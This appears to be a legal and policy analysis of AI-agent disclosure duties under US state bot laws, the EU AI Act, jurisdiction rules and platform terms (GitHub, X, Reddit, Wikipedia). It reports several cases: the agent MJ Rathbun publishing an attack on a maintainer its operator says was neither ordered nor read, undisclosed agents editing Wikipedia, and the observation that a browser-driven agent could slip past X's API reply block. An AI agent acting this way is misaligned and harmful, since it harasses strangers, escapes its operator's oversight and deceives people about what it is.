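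The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) is the easiest bot-disclosure law to enforce against a campaigning hobbyist. It requires disclosure at the outset when someone uses a bot to seek support for a candidate, party or public question, and it doesn't require proof of an intent to mislead. Its sales rule covers "merchandise or real estate" without defining merchandise, so it might not apply to an agent that sells web repairs. DLA Piper's summary omits the election rule and would falsely reassure a campaigner.

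The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires disclosure when a reasonable consumer might believe they are dealing with a human. It isn't limited to public-facing sites, so it would cover a sales email that the BOT Act probably misses. But it applies only to trade and commerce with a consumer, so an agent that emails a stranger to discuss their novel wouldn't have to disclose that it's an AI.

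The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mostly requires sellers to answer honestly when a consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to an AI. People in licensed occupations must disclose without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical or financial advice. Anyone accused of violating Utah's consumer protection statutes also cannot use as a defence that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. That provision would be useful elsewhere. Under the BOT Act, by contrast, an operator can deny intent by pointing to the agent's independence. According to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), another Utah chatbot bill failed this year.

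Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A hobbyist's agent that writes to maintainers doesn't make such decisions. Comparisons published before May, including DLA Piper's, describe the repealed Act.

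California also enacted AB 1609 in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law requires large businesses to disclose that a customer service chatbot is not human if customers are likely to think otherwise. Its $500 million revenue threshold excludes hobbyists. SB 1000, signed in the same session, removed a threshold of one million monthly users from the state's AI Transparency Act, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). That Act mainly concerns marks embedded in content from publicly accessible generative systems. Removing the threshold may bring more small developers under the Act, but a person who runs an agent privately isn't offering a system to the public.

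| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Who may sue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act | Any person using a bot | Deception about identity and content, aimed at a sale or vote | The Act names nobody | In force |
| New Jersey bot law | Any person using a bot | Selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or seeking support in an election | The state, for penalties of $2,500 to $10,000 or an injunction | In force |
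| Maine chatbot law | Any person using a chatbot or similar technology | Trade with a consumer who might reasonably think it is human | The attorney general and others entitled to sue under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act | In force |
| Utah chapter 13-77 | Suppliers, and people in licensed occupations | A consumer's clear question, or a high-risk conversation in a licensed occupation | The state's consumer protection division, for up to $2,500 per violation | In force |
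| Colorado SB 26-189 | Users of automated decision tools | A tool materially influences a consequential decision | The attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable user would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | People injured by a violation | In force |
| California AB 1609 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | A customer service chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person | Public prosecutors, for up to $10,000 per violation | Signed; starts January 2027 |

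The BOT Act doesn't specify how it is enforced, which is a weakness. A public prosecutor could probably use the Unfair Competition Law, as the analysts expected for AB 410, but that law concerns business practices, so it would be a much better fit for an agent that sells repairs than for one that posts as an imaginary teacher.

### Companion-chatbot laws

States have recently focused mostly on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Laws on these chatbots don't require a commercial or electoral aim, so they might seem more likely to cover agents that contact strangers. California's SB 243 covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. According to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*, users harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's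 fees.

Companion-bot laws are meant to protect the people who use a chatbot. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws, all of which require the provider to tell users that they are communicating with an AI. A maintainer who receives one code submission from an agent is not a user in the ordinary sense and has no ongoing relationship with the agent.

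A stranger might have a better case if an agent with a long memory befriended them and wrote every day for months, because the agent would then be doing much of what SB 243 describes. The operator could still argue that they never offered anyone a companion chatbot and that the stranger only received messages. A court would have to stretch the law somewhat to cover this, though less than it would for a single email.

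Tobey and colleagues point out that the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions that cover any bot that simulates human conversation. An OpenClaw agent fits that description. But each law has exceptions for business or other narrow uses, and they all still put duties on the bot's provider. It isn't obvious that a private person who sets up an agent for their own use provides it to the people it contacts.

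Summaries also give different start dates for Connecticut's law. Tobey and colleagues give 2027, while Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 for the state's SB 5. Oregon's and Washington's laws both start on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Wiley adds that both allow private lawsuits. New York has had a companion chatbot law since November 2025. Another New York law, on harmful chatbot behaviour towards children, also starts on 1 January, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

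### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

The Trump administration has tried to discourage state regulation of AI. GLACIS (2026) lists an executive order of 11 December 2025, a Justice Department task force to litigate against state AI laws and a White House proposal from March 2026. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. Only Congress or a court could, and as of June neither had. In late October, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI while states continued to pass laws. The bot and chatbot laws in the table therefore still stand, though companies may challenge individual ones, as x.AI has.

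### Email, calls and deceptive trade under federal law

No federal rule on commercial email requires anyone to disclose that an AI wrote it. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 does require promotional emails to have accurate sender information, a valid postal address and a way to opt out. An agent that advertises its operator's services must provide something close to principal disclosure, but can omit status disclosure. These requirements don't apply to an agent that writes to a stranger because its operator is curious.

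Telephone calls fall under a different law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Federal Communications Commission extended this restriction to AI voice clones after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire residents not to vote. Such calls to mobile phones generally need the recipient's prior consent, even if the caller isn't selling anything, and the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call.

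California also requires some automated calls to begin with a human voice that identifies the business or organisation behind the call, asks for consent and says whether the recorded message uses an artificial voice, according to an Assembly analysis reproduced by CalMatters. An agent that converses live may not count as playing a "prerecorded message", so the rule may not cover it. Even so, a hobbyist whose agent phones strangers faces much stricter rules than one whose agent emails them.

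The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices in any medium. According to DLA Piper, the Act can require a business to disclose a chatbot if people wouldn't expect one and its presence is likely to affect what they buy or do. State consumer protection laws work similarly. An agent that posts product reviews for its operator's business without disclosure could break these rules, while one that its operator runs for fun to review novels almost certainly wouldn't.

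### The First Amendment objection

The limit to sales and votes was partly a concession to free speech concerns. The version of SB 1001 that senators considered in April 2018 required an intent to mislead, but not a commercial or electoral aim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed that version. In a letter quoted in CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018), the group said bot speech is often "speech of natural persons processed through a computer program". It feared that mandatory labels would discourage uses "ranging from poetry to political speech".

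In a second letter, EFF (2018) sympathized with worries about Russian bots but asked the bill's sponsor to withdraw it until he had fixed its constitutional problems. EFF later worked with his office on amendments. It also opposed a provision that it believed could lead to the removal of lawful human speech and threaten online anonymity. EFF called the final, narrower Act a crucial victory.

The constitutional argument is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. If someone uses software to publish poems, a compulsory label adds words they didn't choose and may change how readers receive the poems. Governments have more freedom to require disclosures in advertising, where the speaker is proposing a transaction, but they need a better justification for other speech. In opposing AB 410, EFF argued that labelling harmless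 bots served no significant interest. But EFF thought disclosure might well make sense for an AI that Google demonstrated making phone calls.

Oakland Privacy added an argument about anonymity, saying that people use aliases to avoid harassment or losing their jobs and that whistleblowers may come to rely on bots. One of its members had built a bot that posted on Twitter whenever a local council in the San Francisco Bay Area was due to discuss surveillance technology. The group thought the BOT Act was right to focus on malicious uses.

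The Assembly's privacy committee answered these objections in its analysis of AB 410. It had raised First Amendment concerns itself in 2018, but argued that generative AI had changed the facts. It reasoned that a programmer who writes a bot's answers in advance is speaking through the bot, while nobody chooses the text a language model produces, so that text has a weaker connection to any person's speech. The committee relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in the Supreme Court's 2024 case *Moody v. NetChoice*, which suggested that technology may "attenuate the connection" between an algorithm's output and a human's right to speak.

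This reply is promising but not conclusive. Barrett was writing only for herself, in a case about how social media companies moderate content, and the majority generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects companies' editorial choices when algorithms carry them out. The committee also quoted the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who think people may be speaking through a model if they carefully shape it to express their own views. That argument fits some hobbyists better than most companies. Someone who spends weeks refining an agent's personality and opinions has a better claim to its speech than a bank has to its customer service chatbot's.

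MJ Rathbun's operator would have difficulty making this argument. They say they neither ordered nor read the attack on Shambaugh, so it is hard to call it their own expression. An operator could claim the post as protected speech, but would then take on much more responsibility for what it said about Shambaugh.

The committee's other reply applies no matter who is speaking. A bot covered by AB 410 could say anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot, and courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements on the ground that they burden speech less than other restrictions do. The committee also saw an important public interest in letting people know whether they are talking to a human in almost any setting where they might be mistaken. However, familiar examples of valid disclosure rules often come from commerce and election spending, so they give weaker support for requiring a bot to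 label a poem.

AB 410's limits would probably have helped it in court. It covered only bots that communicated autonomously and could pass for human, and the disclosure it required was a short fact that few operators could dispute. The anonymity objection is weak against such a rule, because a whistleblower's bot can disclose that it is a bot without revealing who runs it. A law that made operators give their names would be much harder to defend. An operator who wanted to publish anonymously through an agent would rely on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

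## Does it matter where the operator and the stranger are?

Location matters under both the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act. The AI Act can apply because of where the operator is, where the agent goes into service or where people use its output. The BOT Act, which covers bots that deceive people to make a sale or win a vote, applies only if the person deceived is in California. Even when one of these laws applies, it may not be enforceable against an operator on another continent.

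### The AI Act's three routes

Under Article 2(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act applies to:

- providers who place an AI system on the market or put it into service in the Union, wherever they are based
- deployers who are established or located in the Union
- providers and deployers in a third country (any country outside the Union) "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union"

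The rule for deployers depends on where the deployer is. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that it doesn't depend on where the system was developed, and the rule doesn't mention where the server is either. An American freelancer who lives in Lisbon and runs an agent on a rented machine in Virginia is therefore a deployer in the Union.

Suppose the same freelancer wrote the agent and counts as its provider. They put it into service only if they supplied it for their "own use in the Union", and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The freelancer could argue that the use happens in Virginia, but that seems weak because they are using the agent from Lisbon. If the argument succeeded, they might avoid a provider's duties altogether, because the rule on output covers only providers in third countries.

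Legislators added the output rule to stop people from avoiding the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page gives the example of a European company that hires a contractor abroad to run an AI system and send back the results. The recital limits the rule to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that the output "is used" there. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so it's unclear how much intention matters.

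The Act doesn't define "used" either. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which examines organisations in four African countries, finds no detailed test in the Act and little official guidance on incidental access. Bartylla proposes a test in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*. Under this test, if a system controls something in a physical place, such as the cooling in a server farm, its output is used in that place. If another EU law already covers similar risks, that law's territorial limits apply. If neither approach fits, the affected person's location decides where the output is used, and Bartylla puts Article 50 in this group.

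On this reading, an email that an agent in Ohio sends to a stranger in Lyon is output used in the Union. Bartylla accepts that this gives the Act a very broad reach. This is still the most natural reading for a disclosure rule, because the notice is meant to inform the recipient.

### The Commission's limits

The Commission narrowed the output rule in the final Guidelines. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists territorial reach among the points clarified since the May 2026 draft.

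The European Commission says in paragraph 10 that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the EU should not by itself trigger the duties for non-EU providers. This limit applies only to providers whose systems are not on the market or in service in the EU. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can still treat the output as non-compliant.

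Under paragraph 13, a deployer outside the Union has transparency duties if it "itself foresees" that its output will be disseminated and used in the Union. This includes directing or authorising distribution there, and the Commission gives posting deepfakes on the open internet as an example. A deployer isn't bound if the content reaches people in the Union through channels it could not foresee or control.

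The deepfake example is very broad, because almost everything on the open internet is accessible in Europe. The CJEU has been more cautious in other areas of law. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), a consumer contracts case, it held that a trader does not direct its activities to a country merely because people there can open its website. A US consultant whose agent publishes an unlabelled article about an Ohio school board could cite that ruling to argue that nobody in the Union "uses" the article in any meaningful sense. A hobbyist wouldn't need the argument, because the personal-use exclusion applies to deployers wherever they live.

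### What does an operator foresee when the agent picks the recipient?

The Commission's test is easy to apply when a person decides where to send something. An American who tells an agent to write to five galleries in Berlin foresees use in the Union. An American who tells it to ask restaurants in Tulsa about wheelchair access does not foresee that use, even if the agent decides to consult an expert in Vienna.

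MJ Rathbun's operator gave an instruction somewhere between these two, telling the agent to look for scientific software projects and submit code, without naming any projects. If the operator was in the US, they may never have thought about Europe, but open-source projects have maintainers all over the world, so the agent was very likely to encounter a European one.

The operator could point to the words "itself foresees", which suggest that the deployer must actually have expected the contact. They could also call a single message to a maintainer in Lyon incidental. However, the Commission regards European viewers as foreseen when someone posts a deepfake online, even though that person doesn't choose who sees it. An operator who lets an agent contact anyone has also arguably authorised it to contact Europeans.

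Paragraph 31 of the Guidelines supports the same conclusion, because the Commission expects disclosure even when a provider can't predict whom an agent will meet. It would be odd if the same unpredictability exempted a provider abroad. A court would probably ask what a reasonable operator would have expected from the instructions, because a test based only on what the operator actually expected would reward operators who never read their agent's logs.

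If the operator had forbidden the agent to contact people in the Union and it did so anyway, that might count as "unauthorised" use, although the Commission was probably thinking of human customers who ignore a provider's terms. Bartylla argues that holding a provider liable would be disproportionate if it had done everything reasonable to prevent use in the Union, for example by adding warnings. A sentence in a personality file probably wouldn't be enough. Blocking European addresses in the mail tool would be more convincing, but an email address often doesn't reveal where its owner lives. It would be much easier to have the agent tell everyone it is an AI.

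### When can a US state reach an operator elsewhere?

The BOT Act applies only when the person being deceived is in California. The operator can be anywhere, so someone in Texas can violate the Act by deceiving a person in California. The Act doesn't expressly require the operator to know where the other person is.

A California court still needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. According to Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the constitutional starting point is that an out-of-state defendant must have sufficient "minimum contacts" with the state. For harmful acts, courts often apply a test from *Calder v. Jones*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the defendant must have acted intentionally, expressly aimed the act at the state and caused harm they knew somebody would suffer there.

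It is hard to say when online conduct is aimed at a state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court left "questions about virtual contacts for another day". The law firm Clark Hill quotes that line in discussing the leading recent case, *Briskin v. Shopify*. Shopify, a Canadian company, processes payments for online shops. Brandon Briskin sued it in California, alleging that it extracted his personal data when he bought something from one of those shops. Shopify argued that it operated nationwide and was "agnostic" about where its customers were.

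In April 2025, the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let Briskin's case against Shopify proceed. It held that an interactive platform expressly aims its conduct at a state when its contacts there are its own choice and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous", even if it seeks a nationwide audience. According to Duane Morris, Shopify had conceded that it could know Briskin's device was in California. Thirty states and Washington, D.C. had supported Briskin, arguing that they otherwise couldn't enforce their consumer protection laws against such companies.

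The decision helps a stranger in one respect, because the court treated the contact as Shopify's even though its software dealt with Briskin automatically and no employee picked him. An operator therefore can't rely only on the argument that the agent chose whom to contact. If the agent wrote to the maintainer after reading a profile that gave their location as San Francisco, a plaintiff could argue that the operator had the same kind of knowledge as Shopify.

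The comparison with Shopify is weaker for hobbyists. Shopify dealt with Californians routinely and for profit, whereas one message to one Californian looks a lot like an isolated or fortuitous contact. The court also required that the claim arise from the defendant's contacts with the state and that jurisdiction be reasonable, as Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* explains. Making a private person defend a lawsuit across the country is less reasonable than making a large company do so.

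The BOT Act's limits reduce the jurisdiction problem. An operator whose agent poses as a Fresno voter to defeat a California ballot measure has clearly targeted California. Jurisdiction would be harder to establish over someone whose agent offers website repairs to businesses nationwide, though *Briskin* has made this easier.

Courts elsewhere may be less willing to hear such cases. Bloomberg Law describes a split between the Ninth Circuit and other federal appeals courts, which require conduct directed specifically at the state. The Supreme Court had a chance to resolve the split in *Meta v. Vermont*. Vermont's highest court had allowed the state to sue Meta because the company purposefully profited from its users there, but noted that the Supreme Court had not fully settled the issue (Valley News, 2026). Meta asked the Supreme Court whether a "forum-agnostic" business model is enough for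 jurisdiction (SCOTUSblog, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*). The Court declined to hear the appeal in May 2026 without giving reasons (Fortune, 2026), which lets the case against Meta continue but sets no precedent.

### Can a state regulate conduct outside its borders?

The US Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from it that states may not burden that trade too heavily. An operator in Oregon might argue that California is in effect regulating what people do in Oregon.

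The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has practical effects in other states.

An older case, *State v. Heckel* (2001), is closer to an agent's emails. Washington's supreme court upheld a state law against misleading commercial email in a case against an Oregon man who had sent bulk advertising to people in Washington. The law mainly required senders to be truthful, which the court thought put very little burden on honest businesses.

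A duty to disclose a bot is similarly easy to meet and applies equally to operators inside and outside the state. However, the Washington law covered only senders who knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient lived in Washington. The BOT Act has no such express condition, so an operator who had no way of knowing a stranger was in California would have a better objection than Heckel did. Conflicting state rules would also strengthen the objection, but an operator can meet most current state rules by disclosing the bot clearly at the start.

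### The combinations compared

The AI Act column below applies only to operators who have a duty under Article 50, either as providers or as deployers. Many hobbyists have no such duty, wherever they are.

| Operator | Stranger | Does the AI Act apply? | Does a US bot-disclosure law apply? | Practical reach, if the operator is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | No | Good: the operator is within reach of a national authority |
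| EU | US | Probably | Only if the stranger's state has one and the agent's aim fits it | Fair for an EU authority, poor for a US state |
| US | EU | Arguably, under the output rule | Usually not | Poor |
| US | US | Rarely | Only if the stranger's state has one and the agent's aim fits it | Good within one state, less certain across state lines |
| Unknown | EU or US | Arguably if the stranger is in the EU, otherwise it depends on the operator | Same as for a known operator | None until somebody finds the operator |

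**EU operator, EU stranger.** This is the simplest combination because the Act applies if the operator is in the EU or uses the agent there, so nobody has to decide where the output went. If the household exemption doesn't apply, the GDPR may also require the operator to identify themselves.

**EU operator, US stranger.** An American may get more protection from a European operator than from an American one. Article 50(1) requires disclosure to "the natural persons concerned" and doesn't limit this to people in the Union. The Commission also says in paragraph 11 that "all natural persons" who interact with a system must be informed. Recital 22 mentions protecting people in the Union to explain why the Act reaches providers abroad, and doesn't reduce the duties of those already covered. The GDPR also applies to controllers established in the Union, even when they use the data of people who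 live elsewhere.

The American could complain to a European authority, since the right to complain isn't limited to residents. Suing in California would be less useful even if the court accepted jurisdiction, because the American would probably need a European court's help to collect any money.

**US operator, EU stranger.** An American who wrote their own agent can dispute what they foresaw, and can also argue that they aren't a provider under the Act's definitions. Own use counts only if it is "in the Union", so, read literally, the definitions exclude someone who builds and runs an agent in Ohio. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the output rule with few providers to cover, and Recital 22 expressly extends the Act to systems that nobody has put into service in the Union. But the argument is credible, and a hobbyist could combine it with the doubt about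 whether purely private use counts as "own use".

OpenClaw's foundation is American, but if it counts as a provider, the Commission's exception for incidental use wouldn't protect it, because people in the EU can download the software.

The GDPR may not protect the stranger either. It applies to controllers outside the Union mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor those people's behaviour. An agent that looks up a maintainer and sends one email with a question is probably doing neither, but one that follows the maintainer's activity for weeks might be monitoring them.

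Even a clear breach would be hard to punish. US courts traditionally don't collect other countries' fines, so a US operator with no property or business in Europe could probably ignore a European fine.

When the operator and the stranger are both in the US, the AI Act is relevant mainly if the agent also publishes something that people use in the EU. The Act could still help indirectly, because developers who built disclosure into an agent framework for Europeans would probably ship the same default to Americans. Otherwise the stranger depends on state law, which is limited to commercial and electoral uses.

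### When nobody knows where the operator is

A stranger in the EU can make a case under the AI Act without knowing where the operator is. The ordinary rules apply if the operator is in the EU, and the output rule may apply if the operator is elsewhere. But without knowing the operator's location, the stranger can't tell which defences the operator has or whether a fine could be collected.

If the stranger is in the US, the operator's location could determine whether the AI Act applies. State bot-disclosure laws are easier to assess because they depend on where the stranger is and the purpose of the contact. A court would still need to know who the defendant was and what connected them to the state.

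An agent's behaviour may reveal very little about its operator's location. A person's posting times can suggest a time zone, but the agent MJ Rathbun was active day and night. A rented server's address shows where the machine is, but the operator may be on another continent.

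## Do platform and model-company rules require disclosure?

Some platforms require more disclosure than any of the laws do. X (formerly Twitter) requires operators to label an automated account (status disclosure) and name whoever runs it (principal disclosure). GitHub, where MJ Rathbun submitted its code, requires neither in its Terms of Service. Operators accept such terms when they open an account, so the terms bind hobbyists as well as companies, usually regardless of country.

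### GitHub wants a responsible human

Under GitHub's Terms of Service, in effect since 27 April 2026, only a human may create an account. An agent can use a "machine account", which is only for automated tasks. An individual must set it up, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is ultimately responsible. Each person may have one free personal account and one free machine account.

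GitHub therefore requires someone to be responsible for every agent, but doesn't require that person to be identified to other users. Individuals can open a free account without giving their real name, and the terms don't require machine accounts to be labeled. MJ Rathbun's profile didn't mention AI, but that alone would not breach the terms. It would be a breach if the agent had registered the account itself.

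GitHub may suspend any account at any time, with or without a reason. According to Shambaugh, the agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its code submission, comments and blog, so a single suspension would probably have stopped all three. He asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. The account was no longer active by the time he wrote about the operator's statement.

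GitHub's main changes in 2026 deal with the number of contributions. *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (GitHub, 13 February 2026) announced that projects could turn off pull requests (proposed code changes) or accept them only from collaborators. It appeared two days after MJ Rathbun's log of the attack, but GitHub presented the settings as general controls, useful for read-only projects, for example.

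GitHub later let projects cap how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. Requests opened by an agent count towards its user's cap, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million, but a human still takes about as long to review one as before. OpenClaw representative Vincent Koc welcomed the caps and said the project had been forced to build its own bots to fight spam.

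A cap wouldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun, which started the argument at matplotlib with a single open request. GitHub concedes that caps in individual projects do nothing against someone who sends requests to hundreds of projects, and it is exploring controls that work across projects. These tools save maintainers time, but maintainers can't use them to find out whether a contributor is human.

### X requires a label and an operator

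X's developer rules apply to automated accounts that use its API, the interface through which programs read and post. Each account must show an "Automated" label on its profile, say in its bio that it is a bot and who operates it, and link to an account managed by a human. It must not impersonate a human, even if X has approved its use of AI.

X's *About automated account labels* says that a person who turns on the label also links their own account to the bot, so everyone can see who manages it. This is more reliable than having the agent state a name, because the link comes from someone who manages the bot. It resembles the proof Shambaugh wanted from anyone claiming to own MJ Rathbun. However, the person's account can be under a pseudonym, so a stranger learns which account to complain to but not necessarily the person's legal name.

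X also restricts when bots can contact people. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require operators to get written approval before running an AI reply bot. The bot may then reply only to people who have asked for or clearly invited contact, and only once per interaction. The rules also ban unsolicited automated direct messages and all automated likes. The ban on likes goes further than the EU's marking rule, which may not cover likes.

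For strangers, the ban on unsolicited contact matters more than the label, because an agent that followed the ban would never approach them. Operators who break the rules may lose visibility in search or have their accounts suspended. Controlling the website through a browser instead of the API can lead to permanent suspension.

In February 2026, X began enforcing part of this automatically. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that the API now rejects an automated reply unless the original poster has mentioned or quoted the replying account. The block only affects programs that use the API. A self-hosted agent could still try to reply through a browser, as a person would, and X would have to detect it some other way.

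X's pages are inconsistent about whether the label is required. According to the help page, the Automation rules require it, but the April text of those rules doesn't mention it, and the help page still describes labels as a feature for accounts invited to a test. An operator who missed the developer page could reasonably think the label was optional.

### Reddit and Telegram

Reddit began putting an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers can register their bots to get the label, and Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated. Registration gives Reddit a way to contact the developer, but the label doesn't identify the developer to other users.

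If an unlabelled account behaves like a bot, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails the check. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants to do this without learning anyone's real-world identity. Reddit has thus chosen to disclose whether an account is automated but not who runs it, which protects anonymous users but wouldn't have helped Shambaugh find an operator.

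Huffman told users that if they see the label, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person" (Social Media Today). But a missing label doesn't mean that a person wrote the post. The account could belong to an agent that Reddit hasn't caught, or to a person who posts AI-written text, which Reddit lets each community regulate.

Reddit says it removes around 100,000 accounts a day, but that number covers spam and malicious bots in general. We also don't know how many bots Reddit misses, so we can't tell how reliably it catches undisclosed agents. In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Reddit was further restricting its public API and requiring third-party apps to move to Reddit's developer platform. This should bring more bots run by cooperative developers under the label, but an agent that uses Reddit through a browser doesn't need the API.

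The messaging service Telegram labels accounts as bots if developers create them through its bot platform. These accounts normally have usernames ending in "bot", and they can't start a private chat with someone who hasn't contacted them. An agent could still message a stranger first from its operator's ordinary Telegram account, which carries no bot label.

### Wikipedia and the agent that named its operator

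Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot to have its own account and to make it immediately clear that the account is automated. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account, and the operator is responsible for the bot's edits. Operators also need the community's approval before their bots edit articles. Wikipedia therefore requires status disclosure and a form of principal disclosure, though the operator's account can be pseudonymous.

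In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited others. Editors blocked it, and it complained on its blog. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent accepted that the block was fair but called the process uncivil and abrupt after what it described as weeks of productive editing.

The agent also gave its operator's full name without being asked. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the resulting problem. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' real identities, so editors had to consider whether any human was responsible for the disclosure and whether it mattered if the name was correct. An agent can invent a name as easily as a fact about a maintainer, and an innocent person might then get the blame. Operators can avoid most of this difficulty by confirming their link to the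 agent from their own account.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles. One editor bet that anyone in the discussion could create an agent to edit Wikipedia undetected. Nobody knows how many people have done so. The two cases show that Wikipedia's disclosure rules depend heavily on editors noticing undisclosed agents. Operators who expect a block also have a good reason not to disclose their agents.

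Wikipedia's editors responded with a stricter guideline on AI-written text. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that the old guideline only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. The new one lets editors use language models to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided that a human reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content. An agent can't write articles under this guideline, even if it discloses everything about itself. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, linked it partly to agents, which "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

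### Matplotlib's rule, and two projects that closed the door

Open-source projects can set stricter rules than the platform that hosts them. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code who can show that they understand the change. A person may use AI to write a fix, then check it and defend it in the discussion. An agent may not contribute on its own, even if it discloses that it is an AI and its code is good, so the speed of MJ Rathbun's code didn't help its case.

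The rule doesn't require disclosure, but it works much better if agents disclose what they are. Asking a contributor to explain a change can expose a person who has pasted in code they don't understand, but it's a poor way to detect an agent, because language models are usually good at explaining code. Shambaugh could apply the rule to MJ Rathbun because its website had revealed that it was an agent.

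Matplotlib's rule also partly serves the purpose of principal disclosure. It requires a human to take part and answer for the code, so a maintainer has someone to talk to, though that person doesn't have to use their real name.

Other projects have gone further. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, now accepts pull requests by invitation only. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because it was getting too many AI-generated ones. Both had tried disclosure first. In 2025, Ghostty told contributors to disclose any AI help, and curl asked people who reported flaws whether they had used AI.

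This suggests that disclosure didn't save the maintainers enough work, either because people ignored the rule or because the maintainers still had too much to read even when contributions were honestly labeled. An invitation system solves that problem by keeping out all strangers, including human beginners, for whom matplotlib had set aside the task that MJ Rathbun took.

### Email has no single rule-maker

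No company can set rules for everyone who uses email, as X does for its own network. A message travels from the sender's mail service to the recipient's under shared technical standards, and anyone can run a mail server. Each service sets terms only for its own customers. Large services such as Gmail also filter or reject incoming mail from bulk senders who don't authenticate their messages or make it easy to unsubscribe, but these bulk-sender rules won't affect an agent that writes a dozen individual emails a day.

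A 2004 technical standard defines an "Auto-Submitted" field for marking automatic email, mainly to stop automatic replies from answering each other forever. An agent's mail tool could easily add the field, but mail programs don't normally show it to the recipient, and nobody requires operators to use it. Strangers who receive an agent's email therefore have to rely on the law, the operator's courtesy or the company behind the model for disclosure.

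### What model companies forbid

Model companies mostly prohibit pretending that AI output came from a human, which is weaker than requiring an agent to introduce itself as an AI. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users prohibited presenting output as human-generated. Google prohibited deceptively claiming that only a human had created something. Meta's acceptable use policy for its downloadable Llama models had a similar ban.

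An agent that never mentions being an AI may not break such a rule. MJ Rathbun's GitHub profile is a borderline case, because it described MJ Rathbun as a "Scientific Coder & Crustacean Enthusiast" without expressly claiming to be a person. A company could reasonably call that a misrepresentation, but the operator could reply that the phrase only described what the software was set up to do.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy came closer to a duty to disclose. It required consumer-facing chatbots, including agents that deal with outsiders, to tell users at the start of a session that they were talking to an AI. It's unclear whether this covered a hobbyist's agent that writes to a maintainer, since the maintainer is neither a consumer nor a user in the ordinary sense. None of these rules required an agent to name its operator.

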